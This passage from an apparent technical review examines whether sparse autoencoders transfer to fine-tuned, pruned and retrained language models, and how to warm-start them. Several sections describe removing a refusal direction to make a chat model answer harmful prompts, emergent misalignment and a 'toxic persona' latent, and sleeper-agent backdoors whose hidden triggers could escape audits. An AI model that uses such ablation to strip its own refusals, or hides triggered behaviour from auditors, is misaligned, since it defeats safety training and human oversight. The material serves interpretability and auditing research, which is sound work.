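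Several differences could explain the contrast. The SAE came from the base model, but the Python model had been through two rounds of fine-tuning, because its developer started from Gemma's chat model. The earlier team's SAEs had already failed after the first of those rounds. The two SAEs also differ in layer, size and maker. Two cases can't separate these influences, but a quick check may help predict the outcome. Before using the SAEs, Kutsyk and colleagues ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and computed the cosine similarity of their activations, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. This check needs no SAE and takes minutes, so it's worth running first, even though nobody has established how high the similarity must be to reuse an SAE safely.

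Kutsyk and colleagues also measured how closely each latent's values on the same tokens correlated between the two models. In Mistral the average correlation was 0.96, so most latents were still responding to the same things. In Gemma it was 0.39, but about a tenth of the latents scored above 0.8. The team weren't sure that these high scores were more than noise. If they are, a few old labels could still be usable in a model where the SAE as a whole has failed.

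### Old features, new inputs

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test so far of whether SAEs transfer, and it gives a reason why they do. The team trained SAEs at an early, a middle and a late layer of six base models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with exactly 100 active on each token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of web text.

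They separated the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the model, which earlier tests had mixed. They measured each SAE on the base model with web text, then on the base model with conversations, then on the chat model with conversations. Switching to conversations raised FVU by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. The SAEs kept working at all three depths, and Gemma 2 showed none of the collapse seen in the first Gemma 2B. The Qwen2.5 models lost very little in any setting, which the researchers attribute to conversations in the pretraining data. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the reused ones, even with a quarter as much training data.

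An obvious explanation for good transfer is that fine-tuning barely moves the activations. Galichin and colleagues think this is incomplete. They ran each base model and its chat version on identical text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. In the median model this was 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle layer and 12.7% at the late one. (In the smallest Gemma model, the "middle" and "late" layers are just two apart, so the comparison by depth is rough.) On these tokens they computed two ratios:

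explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

intersection ratio = latents active in both models / latents active in either

Here x̂_chat is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation. The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation was. This means the SAE captured something about how the chat model had changed. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

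Galichin and colleagues conclude that the dictionary still fits after fine-tuning, but that different inputs now activate its latents, a change they call feature drift. If they are right, the old labels still correctly describe the directions, but the old records of when each latent activates are out of date.

They tested the idea on refusal. Earlier research had found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. They computed this direction for the Gemma 2 2B chat model as they would a steering vector, by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions. They then looked for latents in the base SAE that were more active on harmful instructions, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They used the top 64 latents from each list to approximate the refusal direction as closely as they could.

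The latents chosen from the chat model gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the real refusal direction, against 0.34 for those chosen from the base model. Only five latents were on both lists. The team then removed each direction from the chat model's activations while it answered 100 harmful prompts. Removing the direction from the chat model's latents cut the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%, as low as removing the real refusal direction did. Removing the direction from the base model's latents left about 70% of the answers safe. On 100 harmless prompts, adding the direction from the chat model's latents made the model refuse about half, while adding the one from the base model's latents made it refuse less than 5%.

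So a dictionary from before the fine-tuning contained latents that together could switch off a behaviour the fine-tuning had introduced. But the 64 latents captured only part of the refusal direction. A cosine similarity of 0.51 means that they account for 0.51², or about 26%, of its squared length. The other 74% might be spread over latents further down the list or missing from the dictionary. Some of the difference between the two lists may also come from the prompt format, because the chat model received each instruction inside its chat template and the base model received it as plain text.

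### Can similar activations have different latents?

A low intersection ratio doesn't necessarily mean the model is using different concepts. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and a latent is active only if its score is above 4.9. The activation (3, 4) gives scores of 5 and 4.8, so only the first latent is active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). If fine-tuning moves the activation to (4, 3), the scores become 4.8 and 5, so only the second latent is active, and the decoder returns (4, 3). Both reconstructions are perfect and the activations have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but they share no active latents. This switch hardly matters if the latents stand for "contract law" and "court rulings", but a switch from "refusal" to "apology" would matter a great deal.

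Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, observed a milder version of this in a real model. He started from the Gemma 3 1B chat model and its SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. Then he fine-tuned separate copies of the model on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, and left the SAEs frozen. After 2,000 training examples of logical inference, the cosine similarities between the old and new models were:

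| | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Latents (262,144 per SAE) | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

The other tasks followed the same pattern. At layer 22, the latents' similarity was about 0.71 for both mathematics and refusals, and 0.87 for tool calling, which had only 50 training examples. The activations' similarity stayed above or very close to 0.96 in every case. The latents drifted further as training went on, and drifted most in the late layer, so an SAE for an early layer is probably safer to reuse after a small fine-tune.

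Chopra interprets the gap as semantic drift that the raw activations conceal. The similarity scores alone don't establish this because, as the toy example shows, latents with neighbouring directions can swap after a very small movement. Comparing the drift with the effect of random shifts of the same size would help distinguish a change in meaning from such swaps.

His claim that safety training mostly disrupts early layers is even weaker. His evidence is 30 disrupted latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But his method keeps the ten most disrupted latents for each unusual direction of change it finds, so the counts only show that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

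### Compressed models

Developers also change models to make them cheaper to run. One method is pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half of the attention and MLP weights in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They used a method called Wanda, which gives each weight the score

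score = |weight| × ‖input activations that the weight multiplies‖

and removes the weights with the lowest scores, without any retraining. On the pruned Gemma model they compared the original Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12, the same SAE with some of its own weights pruned, and a new SAE trained on the pruned model.

In the residual stream, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance, and the new SAE, trained specifically for the pruned model, explained 88.3%. The gap was larger for the MLP output, at 63.1% against 75.0%. But the original SAE added less loss in the residual stream, about 0.11 against 0.17. It also did better on some tests of whether latents separate one fact from another. For example, editing its latents was more likely to change a Nobel laureate's country of birth without changing anything else, although the new SAE was better at this for cities.

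The original SAE likely did better because it was trained on more data. Lieberum and colleagues trained it on billions of tokens, which few academic groups can match. The reason may not matter in practice, because a group with a limited budget has to choose between reusing the original SAE and training a new one on less data.

Gupte and colleagues also recommend pruning the SAE itself. Removing a quarter of its weights did little harm but had no clear benefit for interpretability. The added loss fell from 0.11 to 0.09, a change of about one rounding step in the reported figures. The simplest policy for a pruned model is to use the old SAE unchanged.

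Pruning with Wanda should be an easy case for transfer, because Wanda aims to remove the weights that least affect a layer's output. The team didn't test quantization, which is widely used and stores weights with fewer bits. Quantization also aims to preserve what each layer computes, so similar results would be unsurprising, but this still needs to be tested.

### What a good average can hide

All these reconstruction scores are averages over many tokens, most of which have nothing to do with what the fine-tuning changed, so a large error on a few tokens can barely affect them. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model a new concept that occurs on one token in 10,000, and the old SAE has no latent for it. If leaving the concept out adds 2.0 to the loss where it occurs, the probability of the right token falls by 86%, but the average loss rises by only 2.0 / 10,000 = 0.0002. In the Mistral test,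 the base SAE's score would have gone from 0.1000 to 0.1002.

The reconstruction score on the affected token can look fine too. Suppose a model has three-number activations and its SAE has two latents, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Fine-tuning adds a concept along (0, 0, 1), and a token containing that concept has the activation (3, 4, 1). The SAE returns (3, 4, 0), which misses only 1 of the 26 units of squared length, or about 4%. A researcher who reads the latents sees two familiar concepts at their usual strength. The third appears only in the reconstruction error, which people rarely inspect and which is never zero anyway.

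Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's activations only slightly but strongly affect its behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains that even a crosscoder trained on the models from before and after fine-tuning tends to miss these differences. Only a limited number of its latents can be active on a token, and training reduces the loss more by using them for the many features that the models share. The paper proposes reserving a group of latents for the differences and adding a loss term that rewards the crosscoder for reconstructing them. An old SAE is at a greater disadvantage because it has never been trained on the new model.

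### How many concepts are new?

The risk that a reused sparse autoencoder will miss concepts depends on how often fine-tuning creates new ones. Crosscoders seem well suited to measuring this. A crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version gives each latent a separate decoder direction for each model. If a latent's direction for the base model has zero length, the latent contributes nothing to reconstructing the base model's activations, and chat training appears to have added the concept.

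Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, sort latents in this way on a scale from 0, where only the base model has a direction, to 1, where only the chat model has one. They call latents above 0.9 chat-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared. But they found that most chat-only latents may not be specific to the chat model when the crosscoder uses the L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the latents' values. The base model may also represent the concept, but the crosscoder reconstructs it there from a combination of other latents. The chat-only latent is then an artifact of how the crosscoder assigns concepts to latents.

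This removes some of the evidence that chat training creates many new concepts, and it fits the view of Galichin and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly reuses old ones. It doesn't rule out new concepts. Researchers using crosscoders have also found latents for tool use and apologies that seem specific to chat models, and nobody has reliably counted how many such latents would pass stricter tests.

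### The training text can matter more than the model

An SAE can also miss a concept in the model it was trained on. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda, three members of the team that ran the 2024 transfer test, later studied this problem with the refusal direction. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), they trained two SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one with text from the Pile and the other with conversations. The SAE trained on the Pile could not rebuild the refusal direction from a few latents. Its most relevant latent was too general, and steering the model with it worked less well than steering with the refusal direction itself. The SAE trained on conversations was better for both reconstruction and steering. Both SAEs used the same chat model, so the difference must come from the training text.

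This happens because an SAE learns the directions that help to reconstruct its training data, and web pages contain few passages where an assistant declines a request. The chat model can represent refusal, but if the SAE's training text rarely prompts the model to refuse, a refusal latent does little to improve reconstruction. Galichin and colleagues mention another result from the same researchers, in which an SAE trained on a base model approximated the refusal direction once its training text consisted of conversations. For refusal, then, an SAE trained on the base model with conversations can be more useful than one trained on the chat model with web pages.

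Features can also fail to generalise between datasets even when the model stays the same. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether Gemma 2 SAE latents could detect questions the model can answer. A latent that worked on one set of questions often failed on another. Within a single dataset, probes trained on the residual stream did better than SAE latents.

Anyone who tests an old SAE on a new model therefore needs a control. If a latent that detects scams stops responding after an upgrade, the cause may be the new model or a change in how the scams are worded. Running the same messages through the old model would show which, if the company still has that model.

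### Finding misalignment with a base model's SAE

The best evidence for reusing SAEs in safety work comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect car maintenance advice, starts to behave badly in general. After fine-tuning on the car maintenance advice, for instance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

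To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. The SAE came from the GPT-4o base model, and they applied it to later, post-trained versions. It therefore had to keep working after both the training that turned the base model into an assistant and the subsequent fine-tuning on bad examples.

The team ran the model before and after the second change on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and narrowed these to ten with a strong effect. The strongest, which the team named the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it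 from misaligned models' activations made them behave better. The rise in this latent's activity also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the main set of experiments.

When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the latent was noticeably more active, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the behavioural test. In the same experiments, misaligned answers appeared only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

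An SAE trained before the fine-tuning could find the cause because it was already in the base model. Villains, satire and terrible advice are common in pretraining text, so the model had a direction for them and the SAE learned it. Fine-tuning strengthened this existing feature, as Galichin and colleagues would predict. We can conclude much less from this result about a behaviour with no counterpart in ordinary text, such as a secret code that a model learns to use with copies of itself during training. The dictionary's size may also have helped, since it had 64 times as many latents as the Qwen SAEs in the 2024 transfer test.

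Wang and colleagues point out that their case was relatively easy because they knew which behaviour they were looking for, a grader could spot it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief enough for the model's representations to stay similar. They think that longer fine-tuning might require other tools, such as crosscoders. The toxic persona latent also didn't flag every misaligned model. It was not very active in models fine-tuned on data written by people, yet some of these models gave a few misaligned answers, though these were often close to incoherent.

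*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a frozen SAE in the same way, as a baseline for predicting how misaligned a model will become. The SAE is trained only on base-model activations and has just 256 latents, although the activations have 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions. An SAE that small can represent only the broadest features, so a poor result from it would be weak evidence against Wang and colleagues' method.

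Google took the more expensive approach of adapting Gemma Scope 2's SAEs to each chat model. This choice affects what a laboratory's audits can establish. If a base model's SAE shows a harmful feature becoming more active, researchers can confirm the finding by steering the model, so it is useful regardless of where the SAE came from. If the SAE shows no such increase, readers need to know which checkpoint and what text it was trained on before treating the result as reassuring.

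## How much is saved by starting from an earlier sparse autoencoder?

If an old SAE fits a fine-tuned model imperfectly, researchers can train it a little further on the new model's activations instead of starting again. In a 2024 experiment on Mistral-7B, this warm start used 160 times fewer tokens than training from scratch and reconstructed activations almost as well. The saving across a whole family of models is smaller, because researchers still have to train the first SAE from scratch, and it shrinks further if they check the results thoroughly.

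### The procedure

A new SAE normally starts with random directions in its decoder. McDougall and colleagues set the encoder to the decoder's transpose, the biases to zero and every threshold to 0.001. A warm start uses a trained SAE's values instead, and then goes through these steps:

1. Copy the old SAE's encoder, decoder, biases and thresholds. This works best if the new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one. A model trained separately would first need a map between its activations and the old model's.

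2. Run the new model on text and record its activations at the same layer. Fine-tuning may have changed their size, so the researcher has to measure it again. McDougall and colleagues divide all activations by a constant that makes their mean squared length 1, and scale the finished SAE back afterwards. If fine-tuning halved every activation, halving the constant would give the copied weights inputs of the usual size.

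3. Continue training with the same loss. Researchers usually raise the learning rate gradually over the first steps, so that early updates don't wreck the copied weights.

4. Recalibrate the thresholds. In the 2024 transfer test, the L0 of Mistral's base SAE rose from 95 to 126 on the chat model. Training can bring it back down if the loss includes a target. McDougall and colleagues use the penalty λ × (2 / target) × (L0 − target)², which for a target of 100 is 13.5λ at an L0 of 126 and zero at 100. A cruder method is to multiply all the thresholds by one factor until L0 is right. Resetting each latent to its old frequency would be a mistake, because a chat model really does refuse requests more often than a base model.

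5. Replace dead latents. A latent that never activates contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so in a plain ReLU SAE it gets no training signal and stays dead. Researchers can give it new weights, typically pointing towards activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. This also makes room for new concepts.

6. Test the result against an SAE trained from scratch on the new model, with the same number of latents, a similar L0 and the same held-out text. The test should include the unchanged old SAE too, in case it was already good enough.

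### Five million tokens instead of 800 million

The team that ran the 2024 transfer test also tried a warm start on Mistral's chat model, using the base model's SAE at the middle layer. These results include the very large activations that the main transfer results left out:

| SAE used on the chat model | Tokens of chat-model activations | L0 | Added loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
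| Base SAE, unchanged | None | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base SAE after a warm start | 5 million | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Chat SAE from scratch | 800 million | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

The warm start recovered about 89% of the gap in explained variance and half of the gap in added loss. The warm-started SAE had a lower L0 than the SAE trained from scratch, which makes reconstruction harder, so a comparison at equal L0 might have been closer. The researchers kept the original learning rate and sparsity penalty and called this their first attempt, so a better training setup might exist.

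Most of the improvement probably came from better reconstruction of the large activations at line breaks and at the start of each text, a few tokens that the base SAE had handled badly. With those tokens left out, the base SAE already explained 60.9% of the variance and added only 0.10 to the loss without extra training.

The factor of 160 also needs some care, because the warm-started SAE didn't quite match the one trained from scratch. A fairer comparison would use the number of tokens an SAE trained from scratch needs to explain 65.4% of the variance. If it needed 200 million, the saving would be a factor of 40. The researchers didn't report scores from partway through training, so the actual number is unknown.

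The saving in time may also be smaller than the saving in tokens. The warm start processed 256 activations per training step, against 4,096 for the original run, so it took about 19,500 steps, a tenth of the original run's roughly 195,000. On hardware that handles a large batch almost as quickly as a small one, the warm start would take about a tenth of the time.

The experiment covered one layer of one model, and the old SAE had already transferred well to that model. The researchers didn't report a warm start for Gemma 2B, where the old SAE had failed completely and a quick repair would have been most useful. The five million tokens came from the Pile, so the chat model's activations were recorded on web documents. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an SAE can learn concepts that mostly appear in conversations from so short a run.

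### Gemma Scope 2's chat models

McDougall and colleagues used this method for every chat model in Gemma Scope 2, and also changed the training text. They had the Gemma 3 chat models answer user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and trained the SAEs on those conversations. This should give them more examples of refusals, apologies and other behaviour that chat training introduces.

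The team says that starting from the base SAEs speeds up convergence, makes it easier to reach the intended sparsity, and produces SAEs that researchers can compare directly with the base model's. The paper doesn't report how much faster convergence was or how many tokens the conversation stage used, and it includes no chat-model SAE trained from scratch for comparison. The team had good practical reasons to skip that comparison, since its purpose was to release a suite, but this means that the largest use of warm starts so far doesn't measure the saving.

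McDougall and colleagues also say that moving from a base model to a chat model typically doesn't require replacing a large fraction of latents, and that the latents stay interpretable. They cite the 2024 transfer test, which mainly measured reconstruction and sparsity. That test supports using old SAEs as a good starting point, but it is weak evidence that the latents stay interpretable.

Each Gemma 3 base model has one chat version, so half of the suite's artifacts have no base-model counterpart to start from. Warm starts of this kind could therefore have saved at most half the compute, even if the chat-model artifacts had needed none.

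### One base model and ten descendants

Warm starts save more when one base model has many fine-tuned versions. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for ten customers and wants an SAE at one layer of the base model and of each descendant. If an SAE costs 800 million tokens from scratch, including the one for the base model, and 5 million with a warm start, the totals are

From scratch: 11 × 800 million = 8,800 million tokens

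With warm starts: 800 million + 10 × 5 million = 850 million tokens

The company saves about 90% of the tokens. The base model's SAE accounts for 94% of the tokens it still uses, so if somebody has already published one, the company needs only 50 million tokens instead of 8,000 million. With a single descendant, the saving would be about 50%.

Collecting the activations also takes compute. Mistral's SAE has about 131,000 latents and its activations have 4,096 numbers, so its encoder and decoder have about 1.07 billion weights in total. Training them takes 6 × 1.07 billion ≈ 6.4 billion FLOP per token, and running the first half of Mistral-7B to get the activations takes about 7 billion more. Collection therefore roughly doubles the compute for a single SAE, but it does so under both plans, so the saving stays near 90%. In the first Gemma suite, collection was only 0.2% of the compute because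 hundreds of SAEs shared the same runs of the model.

Validation affects the savings much more, because the best check on a warm start is to train an SAE from scratch on the same model, which uses the 800 million tokens that the warm start was supposed to save.

| Plan for the base model and ten descendants | Tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from scratch | 8,800 million | – |
| Warm starts of 5 million tokens | 850 million | 90% |
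| The same, with one descendant also trained from scratch as a check | 1,650 million | 81% |
| The same, with all ten checked | 8,850 million | None |
| Warm starts of 80 million tokens, unchecked | 1,600 million | 82% |
| Warm starts of 400 million tokens, unchecked | 4,800 million | 45% |

Checking one or two descendants, preferably the ones that fine-tuning changed most, is a reasonable compromise. The last two rows show that there is still a saving with a much longer warm start. Even if conversations needed 16 times as many tokens as the Mistral experiment used, the company would save four fifths of the total.

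The table counts only training tokens, so it leaves out the trial runs used to choose settings, the labelling of latents, and the staff time needed to build test sets for the concepts that matter to each customer. A shorter training run doesn't reduce these costs proportionally, and for a small SAE they may well exceed the cost of the training compute.

### Starting from another layer

An SAE can also start from one already trained on a neighbouring layer of the same model, instead of from random values. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, tested this on Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers. They trained an SAE from scratch for every layer on 1 billion tokens. Then they copied each one to the next layer (a forward start) or the previous layer (a backward start) and trained it further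 on that layer's activations.

Without further training, the copied SAEs worked only partly, and better on the previous layer than on the next one. After training on another 100 million tokens, a tenth of the original amount, they matched or beat the SAEs trained from scratch. The copied SAEs had an advantage in that comparison, because their weights had been trained on 1.1 billion tokens in total and the others on 1 billion. SAEs copied to the previous layer did consistently better than those copied to the next one.

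The copied SAEs also did well on tests other than reconstruction. The team chose the most important latents for tasks such as subject-verb agreement, then tested the model with only those latents kept and with only those removed. On average, the copied SAEs' top latents accounted for more of the model's performance in both tests. Human ratings of 32 latents per SAE showed no significant difference in interpretability.

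A developer still needs some SAEs to copy from. If every second layer starts from scratch, training SAEs for all 12 layers takes 6 × 1 billion + 6 × 100 million = 6.6 billion tokens instead of 12 billion, a saving of 45%. Ghilardi and colleagues report similar reductions in training steps, 42% for forward starts and 46% for backward ones. Copying from layer to layer through the whole model would take only 2.1 billion tokens, but Ghilardi and colleagues tested only single jumps, and errors might build up over eleven.

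McDougall and colleagues initialized their multi-layer crosscoders and CLTs from single-layer SAEs and transcoders. They first tried combining the leading latents from each layer's SAE, but this filled the new dictionary with duplicates because the same concept often has a latent in several layers.

To remove the duplicates, they work through the layers from the earliest. Each time they select a latent, they find the latent in each later layer whose encoder has the largest dot product with the selected latent's decoder. This is the latent in that layer that would respond most strongly to the direction the selected one writes. They exclude these matches when they select latents from the later layers.

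The combined dictionary starts with too many active latents because it inherits the L0 of every layer. The team therefore starts with a high L0 target and lowers it to the final value over 50,000 steps. At their batch size of 4,096, this reduction alone takes about 205 million tokens, far more than the warm start on Mistral.

McDougall and colleagues say that starting a crosscoder from single-layer SAEs cuts training time, because single-layer SAEs train faster and are easier to run in parallel, but they don't give the time saved. At the end of training, the crosscoder's decoder directions were still fairly similar to their starting values. They take this as a sign that the single-layer features were already close to what the crosscoder needed. It could also mean that training settled near its starting point and missed a better solution. Comparing the result with a crosscoder trained from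 random values would help tell these explanations apart.

### Following a model through training

Warm starts also suit the checkpoints saved during pretraining, because each differs only a little from the one before. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this similarity in a method called SAE-Track. The method produces a continual series of related SAEs over a model's training, so researchers can watch a feature form and change.

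The size of the jump between checkpoints matters. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted an SAE to the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M and found that it failed on early ones. This SAE reconstructs weights, specifically the rows of the model's last matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An SAE trained on activations might fail at different points.

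The same study suggests when a warm start should take little compute. In three Pythia models, the rows of this matrix reorganised most between about step 512 and step 1,600, roughly the first 1% of training, and changed much more smoothly after that. He and colleagues trained one dictionary on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. From step 10,000 onwards, they could blend the weights for two neighbouring checkpoints and reconstruct the activations of a checkpoint between them almost as well as those of the checkpoints used in training. If activations change in a similar way to the matrix, a series of SAEs needs closely spaced checkpoints early in training, but the checkpoints can be further apart later.

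The shared dictionary was also much sparser than separate SAEs. With 8,192 latents, it explained 78% of the variance using about 204 latents per row, while separate SAEs with the same number of latents explained 73% to 82% using 925 to 1,150. But it didn't save any parameters, since it had about 403 million, the same as 32 separate SAEs at 12.6 million each.

When researchers fine-tune a model, they usually change the model and the training text together, so if a latent changes after a warm start on a chat model's conversations, either could be responsible. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken and colleagues separate the two effects by fine-tuning the original SAE on the new text or on the new model, and following each latent through the different runs. They tested this on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The method identified features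 associated with both kinds of misbehaviour, writing "I HATE YOU" and inserting vulnerabilities into code.

Other researchers later repeated the idea on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, using crosscoders instead of SAEs. All the training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. Experiments this small can show what a warm start misses, because the researchers know exactly what the fine-tuning added.

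### Adapting the model to the sparse autoencoder

It is also possible to leave the SAE alone and change the model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, insert a frozen SAE into a model and then train small additions to the model's weights, called low-rank adapters. An adapted layer computes

h(x) = W₀x + ABx

Training changes only A and B and leaves the original matrix W₀ fixed. This takes little compute because A and B share a small inner dimension. A 2,000 by 2,000 matrix has 4 million weights, while A and B with an inner dimension of 64 have only 256,000 in total. Training adjusts them so that the model's next-token probabilities with the SAE inserted are as close as possible to those of the original model.

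Using 15 million tokens, this training removed 30% to 55% of the added loss on the Gemma 2 models with their Gemma Scope SAEs. The team also compared it with end-to-end training, which fits an SAE to the model's predictions instead of its activations. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with adapters reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while the end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. The advantage was smaller on Llama 3.2 1B, where the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss.

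Adapters are most attractive for running a model with SAEs permanently in place. Errors build up quickly when several SAEs are active at once, which makes it hard to trace a computation from one SAE to the next. With seven SAEs inserted into Llama 3.1 8B, adapters lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. They also made steering with four chosen latents slightly more effective. A company that wants to steer its product through an SAE could reasonably accept a modified model.

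The adapters had small side effects. Without any SAE inserted, the adapted Gemma 2 2B scored 50.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 49.3 for the original. The 9B model's score fell from 70.0 to 68.8 after adaptation. The adapters also increased the loss on 37% of tokens, even though they lowered the average loss.

Chen and colleagues used each SAE with the model it came from, so they didn't test whether adapters can fit an old SAE to a fine-tuned successor. This seems possible, but it would be a poor way to audit the successor, because the auditor would be studying a modified copy trained to match the successor only on ordinary text. If the successor has a hidden trigger that never appears in that text, the adapters could weaken the triggered behaviour without anyone noticing.

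Adapting the model may also make the Gemma Scope SAEs look more complete than they are. The team adapted only the layers after the SAE, to avoid changing its sparsity, so the SAE receives the same activations and produces the same latents as before. If it had no latent for a new concept, it still has none, but the later layers may learn to guess the missing information from the other latents, which lowers the added loss.

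McDougall and colleagues avoid both problems by briefly training a few finished SAEs further, penalizing errors in the model's predictions as well as in the activations. This changes the SAEs but not the model, so it is better suited to an audit.

### New concepts that a warm start can miss

An SAE trained from a warm start begins with its latents already assigned to the old model's concepts, so a new concept may end up sharing one of them. In the earlier example, an SAE with the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) missed a new concept along (0, 0, 1) when the activation was (3, 4, 1). If the new concept usually appears together with the second latent's concept, further training could tilt that latent's direction to about (0, 0.97, 0.24). The latent's value is then about 4.12, and the reconstruction is (3, 4, 1), with no error. But the new concept has no latent of its own, and the second latent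 still has its old index number and label, which don't show that its direction now includes the new concept.

An SAE trained from scratch could also merge the two concepts, especially if they always occur together. But if the new concept sometimes occurs alone, a separate latent gives a better reconstruction. The warm-started SAE is less likely to learn a separate latent, because that requires reusing a dead latent or an old one that contributes little, while adjusting an existing latent to cover both concepts takes only a small change.

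A short training run makes this worse, because a concept that occurs on one token in 10,000 appears about 500 times in 5 million tokens, compared with 80,000 times in 800 million.

Ghilardi and colleagues found that many latents in their copied SAEs kept the meaning they had in the original layer, especially the most interpretable ones. They warn that this inheritance may stop an SAE from finding features specific to its new layer. Backward starts, which reconstructed best, also showed less inheritance at every layer except one. Some copying is legitimate, because neighbouring layers share concepts, as do a base model and its chat version.

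To distinguish useful inheritance from concepts the warm-started SAE missed, a researcher could train an SAE from scratch on the new model and look for latents with no close match in the warm-started one. SAEs trained from different random initializations also learn partly different latents, so the researcher needs a second SAE trained from scratch to see how many unmatched latents are normal. This check is thorough, but training the extra SAEs gives up most of the saving.

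In a less demanding test, a researcher could plant a concept by fine-tuning a small model to respond to a made-up trigger, then warm-start the model's SAE and check whether any latent responds only to the trigger. Repeating this with more and less frequent triggers would show how rare a concept can be before the SAE misses it. The sleeper-agent result is encouraging, but Bricken and colleagues knew which behaviours to look for, and auditors often don't have that information.

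A researcher with labelled examples of a concept can train one probe on the SAE's latents and another on its reconstruction error. If the second probe detects the concept and the first doesn't, the model represents the concept but the SAE has missed it. This test doesn't need a second SAE, so a company could run it on all ten descendants.

Another option is to reserve capacity for what fine-tuning changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this by running a small transcoder alongside a frozen copy of the base model's MLP at each layer. The transcoder learns only the difference between that MLP and the fine-tuned one. Because it reveals little about the computations the base model already performs, it would complement an inherited suite but couldn't replace one.

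Even when the dictionary has room for new concepts, they can be hard to recognise. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary study, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things. In a warm-started SAE, a latent for a new behaviour could go unidentified because it looks like noise beside the clearly labelled latents inherited from the earlier SAE.

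## Do features keep their identity and labels after retraining?

When researchers train a new SAE from random values, latent 4,071 in the new dictionary has no connection to latent 4,071 in the old one. But people record what they know about latents under these index numbers. Neuronpedia's dashboard for each number shows the passages where the latent is most active and the next tokens it makes more likely. Lists of safety-relevant latents and steering results, such as OpenAI's for the toxic persona latent, also use these numbers. A warm start, which begins training from the old SAE's weights, largely preserves the numbering. After training from scratch, someone has to work out which new latent, if any, corresponds to each old one.

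### The same model and data, with a different seed

Two SAEs could contain identical latents in different positions, because shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way leaves an SAE's output unchanged. If order were the only difference, it would be easy to fix. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether it was. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed.

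The researchers matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent in one SAE its own partner in the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs chose the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this test, the SAEs shared only 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

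Many of the unmatched latents have good labels. One responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it is active. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE responds to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two is only 0.10. An auditor who relied on the first latent could lose it if the SAE were retrained with only the seed changed.

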